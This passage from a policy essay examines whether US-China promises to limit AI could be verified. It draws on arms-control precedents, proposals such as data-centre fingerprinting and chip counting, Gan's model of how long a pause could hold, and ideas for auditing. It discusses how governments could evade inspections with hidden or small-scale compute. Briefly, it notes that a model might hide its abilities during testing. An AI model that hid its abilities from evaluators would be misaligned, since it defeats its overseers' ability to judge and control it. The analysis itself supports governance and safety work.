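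The precedent is therefore a reason not to dismiss the September agreement, but only a weak reason to expect limits on AI to follow. The two governments could strengthen the agreement without slowing AI development by defining what counts as an incident and naming the offices that must send and answer messages. When an American or Chinese model causes an accident that its government could hide, a prompt and honest warning to the other government would be stronger evidence of concern for safety than anything either president said in Shenzhen, because the rival could exploit the information.

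## Whether a promise of restraint could be checked

The American and Chinese promises on AI so far include no inspections, which has mattered little because the promises require few changes from either country. If the two governments promised to slow down, each would want to know whether the other had. The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that neither could find out, so no such promise would hold.

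Verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, can deter cheating without catching every case. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed one in three. The premise that a promise of restraint could not be checked well enough therefore holds only if inspectors would catch no more than a third of cheating, or if the governments would not let them in.

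### What else inspectors learn

Rivals could save enormous sums by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A country could end that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that countries refuse because inspectors would learn more than whether the country is complying. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also sees how to attack it.

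Inspectors have to see enough to make cheating a bad bet, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Suppose they must visit at least 30 of a country's 100 missile sites to deter cheating, but visits to more than 20 would teach them how to destroy the rest. No number of visits suits both governments. If a new sensor let inspectors work without entering the buildings, the safe number might rise to 50, and anything from 30 to 50 visits would do. (The numbers are invented.)

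In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, two rivals can always find an agreement if inspection reveals nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. This condition is hardest to meet when civilian and military uses look alike, or when other secrets are kept near what inspectors came to see. AI chips are a hard case because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to plan an air raid. But many of them are in commercial data centres, where inspectors would not see missiles or radar.

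### One success and two failures

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles were small and moved on mobile launchers, which made them harder for satellites to count than missiles in fixed silos. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the Americans had proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such visits to their own factories either.

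In the second round of talks, the Americans asked for close access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Americans knew the new system could miss some cheating, but judged it good enough.

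Inspections failed in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, although by 1996 there was no active weapons programme left. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the United Nations inspectors because he feared for his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Similarly, if China refused to let Americans into a data centre, the refusal alone would be poor evidence that it was cheating.

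The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: inspectors would have had to look deep into civilian biotechnology, including companies' trade secrets, and the great powers doubted that secret cheating would threaten them much. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades. The United States and China would probably both worry more about cheating on advanced AI.

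Inspections are useful only if someone acts on what they find. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. A five-year delay would make detection worthless in a fast-moving AI race.

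### What each side could observe in AI

When the great powers limited battleships by treaty between the world wars, they relied on spies and newspapers instead of inspectors to check compliance, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and satellites can show roughly how big they are. The most advanced chips also come through a narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates their manufacture.

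For a more exact count, a country could declare its chips and let inspectors check. Harack and colleagues think a person walking through a data centre would see little beyond the layout, the equipment and the cables. Inspectors could check each site once and then take samples, because they could not repeatedly examine millions of chips. Armed forces would object to revealing where their chips are. China might also have to reveal how many smuggled American chips it has and how well its own chip factories are doing.

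Large training runs are harder to check, because a satellite cannot show what the chips inside a building are computing. Harack and colleagues propose a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. Devices in a data centre's network record a short digital fingerprint of the data passing through. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint.
2. The developer later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected. The fingerprint proves that these are the same data.
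3. A program there checks whether the training run followed the agreed rules, and reports only the answer.

Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install such recording devices in as little as several months of focused work, though a complete system would take a few years. Some leading chips already have security features that could do part of the job. Adding new features to the chips themselves would be slower, and neither country could easily rule out that the other had hidden something in them.

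The neutral data centre would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies because it would handle complete training plans, which contain enough information to reproduce a model. AI models have also become much better at breaking into computers since Harack and colleagues published their proposal in July 2025. A cruder approach would limit how data centres connect their chips, making very large models slow and expensive to train. Inspectors could check the wiring without learning much else, but the limit would also hinder harmless work.

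Laboratories' safety practices are the hardest to check. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that such tests would miss systems used in secret for cyberattacks or unsafe research. Inspectors could interview staff, but a government could choose loyal staff for secret work. Inspectors could also run their own tests, which can easily show that a model is able to do something dangerous. Proving that it is unable to is very hard, since a model might hide its abilities.

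Experts also don't agree on how much safety work is enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a substitute for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), because the science behind safety cases is still too undeveloped. Such limits are easier to measure, but a laboratory could obey them and still be careless about safety.

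### How long an agreement could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long two rivals could keep an agreement to pause. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind the leader. Both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and either could secretly break the agreement. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. There is less to learn as the gap closes, so a follower that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. The leader has those 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

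Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the country that is behind cheats later, it has more chips to cheat with, so it catches up sooner even though the visible gap has not changed. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts cheating a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

In the main example, each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats scores 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time. If inspectors catch it in time, the race resumes and it scores 1. Let *q* be the probability that they do. Cheating is then worth, on average,

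3.2 − 2.2*q*

Running a secret programme is no better than keeping the agreement if *q*, the chance that inspections find the programme within 12 months, is at least 32%. At the start of the pause, inspections that would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme are enough to meet this threshold.

As the time needed to catch up shrinks, inspections have to find cheating faster, which costs more. The agreement raises each country's payoff from 1 to 2.5, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspections. In the example, 1.5 buys inspections that take 18 months on average to find a secret programme. These deter cheating only while a country that cheats would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. After 18.9 months of the pause, it would need less than that.

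| Change to the example | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| Both countries match each other's safety research | 25.5 months |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | It cannot start |

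The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years. The agreement in Gan's main example would last less than a third as long. The follower's own research also matters a great deal, and American chip controls affect it by keeping China's computing power low. This gives Washington more time to catch cheating, but it also gives China less reason to sign an agreement that would keep it in second place.

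Gan chose the scores and the points deducted for inspection as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The figure also looks optimistic for two reasons. First, it comes with only a 32% chance of detecting cheating. A government that wanted a 90% chance would need six times as much inspection at the start. The deduction for that would be 5.2 points, far more than the agreement is worth. Second, Gan counts only the resources that inspections use, not the military secrets they might reveal.

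But Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing whatever the two countries do. They could also agree to stop adding chips, which is one of the easier promises to check. The catch-up time would then stop shrinking, though customers in both countries would have to manage with existing chips.

A more dangerous race does not always make the agreement stronger. When Gan assumes that a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower would know this, so no amount of inspection would deter it. The leader's threat to restart would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made racing survivable enough, and the agreement could then hold only until month 10.4.

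### Smaller and less visible facilities

Counting chips may work only for a while, because better algorithms let developers train the same model with less computing power, and a laboratory could spread the work over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that both will happen, so their proposals do not depend on AI remaining in giant data centres.

Inspectors would check small computing jobs at random to detect a forbidden training run that had been split up. If a laboratory split the run into 1,000 jobs and inspectors examined 1% of all jobs, the chance that they would pick at least one of the 1,000 is over 99.99%. They would still have to recognise that job as part of a larger run, and the method works only on chips they know about.

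Hidden chips are a bigger problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 5 million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them, leaving 50,000. If a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips three months to train, the hidden chips could train it in six. If better algorithms halve the work every year, the hidden chips could train it in three months a year later, and in about three weeks after three years. Inspectors would have to halve the number of missing chips every year to keep the same warning time. The best gaming chips are also nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and inspectors could hardly count those in people's homes.

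The objection is strong against a permanent ban on a particular kind of model but weaker against a pause of a year or two, particularly if governments use that time to learn how to make the next models safe.

### Approaches that need less trust

Some forms of cooperation do not depend on catching cheats. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its systems safer because it considers that necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and experts would meet to share warnings and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, and to show each other what they were doing. Sheehan opposes loosening chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety promises, arguing that a half-hearted promise would not produce serious safety work.

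Sheehan argues that experts who meet can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk. The meetings would not prove that either side was telling the truth. But without them, each government is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety altogether. In a trust dilemma, correcting that mistake could be enough to make both more careful. It would not restrain a government set on racing, and Sheehan accepts that the approach may be insufficient.

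The two countries could go further and share safety research, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons. Sheehan favors sharing methods that improve safety much more than capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Some cases are harder to judge. For example, a good test of whether a model can design a new pathogen may also show how to build a model that can.

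A country offered safety technology may also distrust it. When the United States considered sharing nuclear control technology with Pakistan, Pakistani officials feared that the Americans could use it to disable Pakistan's weapons, according to Harack and colleagues. A Chinese laboratory would have the same reason to refuse American monitoring software. It could safely use a published method, because its own engineers could write the software and test whether it worked. They could not tell whether the Americans had withheld a better method, but even a weaker one would make Chinese models safer.

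Outside auditors could also keep each government's secrets from the other. In principle, an auditor could see everything and tell the rival government only whether a laboratory had kept its promises. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for lessons in the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear technology to military use. But the CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq, which shows why China might not trust an international body.

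Each government could instead audit its own companies while an international organisation checks that the government's rules meet a common standard, as happens in civil aviation. This would expose fewer secrets, but each government would have to trust the other's regulators. It might work for commercial chatbots, which both governments want to be reliable, but it would be much less convincing for a secret military project.

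### Which promises could be checked

Harack and colleagues distinguish between what countries could verify today and what they could verify after five years of serious effort. Applied to the promises that Washington and Beijing have made or might make, the evidence suggests roughly this:

| Promise | With present means | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|
| Not to build very large new data centres | Mostly, by satellite and spying | Yes |
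| To share safety research | Whether it works, but not whether it is complete | Much the same |
| To report AI incidents | Only if the other country learns of them independently | Perhaps |
| To keep training runs below a set size | No | Probably, with devices in data centres |
| To test every advanced model thoroughly | Only in part, for public products | Partly, if experts agree on standards |
| To stop looking for better algorithms | No | Probably not |
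| To keep people in control of weapons | Hardly at all | Only to a limited extent |

The fourth premise is therefore right, for now, about a promise to limit training, the kind that would do most to slow a race. But governments could change that by building the necessary equipment. They could start preparing before reaching any agreement, for example by keeping AI data centres away from military bases so that inspectors could later visit them safely.

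A promise to stop building giant data centres would slow both countries and would be hard to break in secret, even now. But the two countries would struggle to agree on the terms, because American companies control far more computing power than Chinese ones. A freeze would leave China far behind, and a limit high enough to let China catch up would require the United States to give up its lead.
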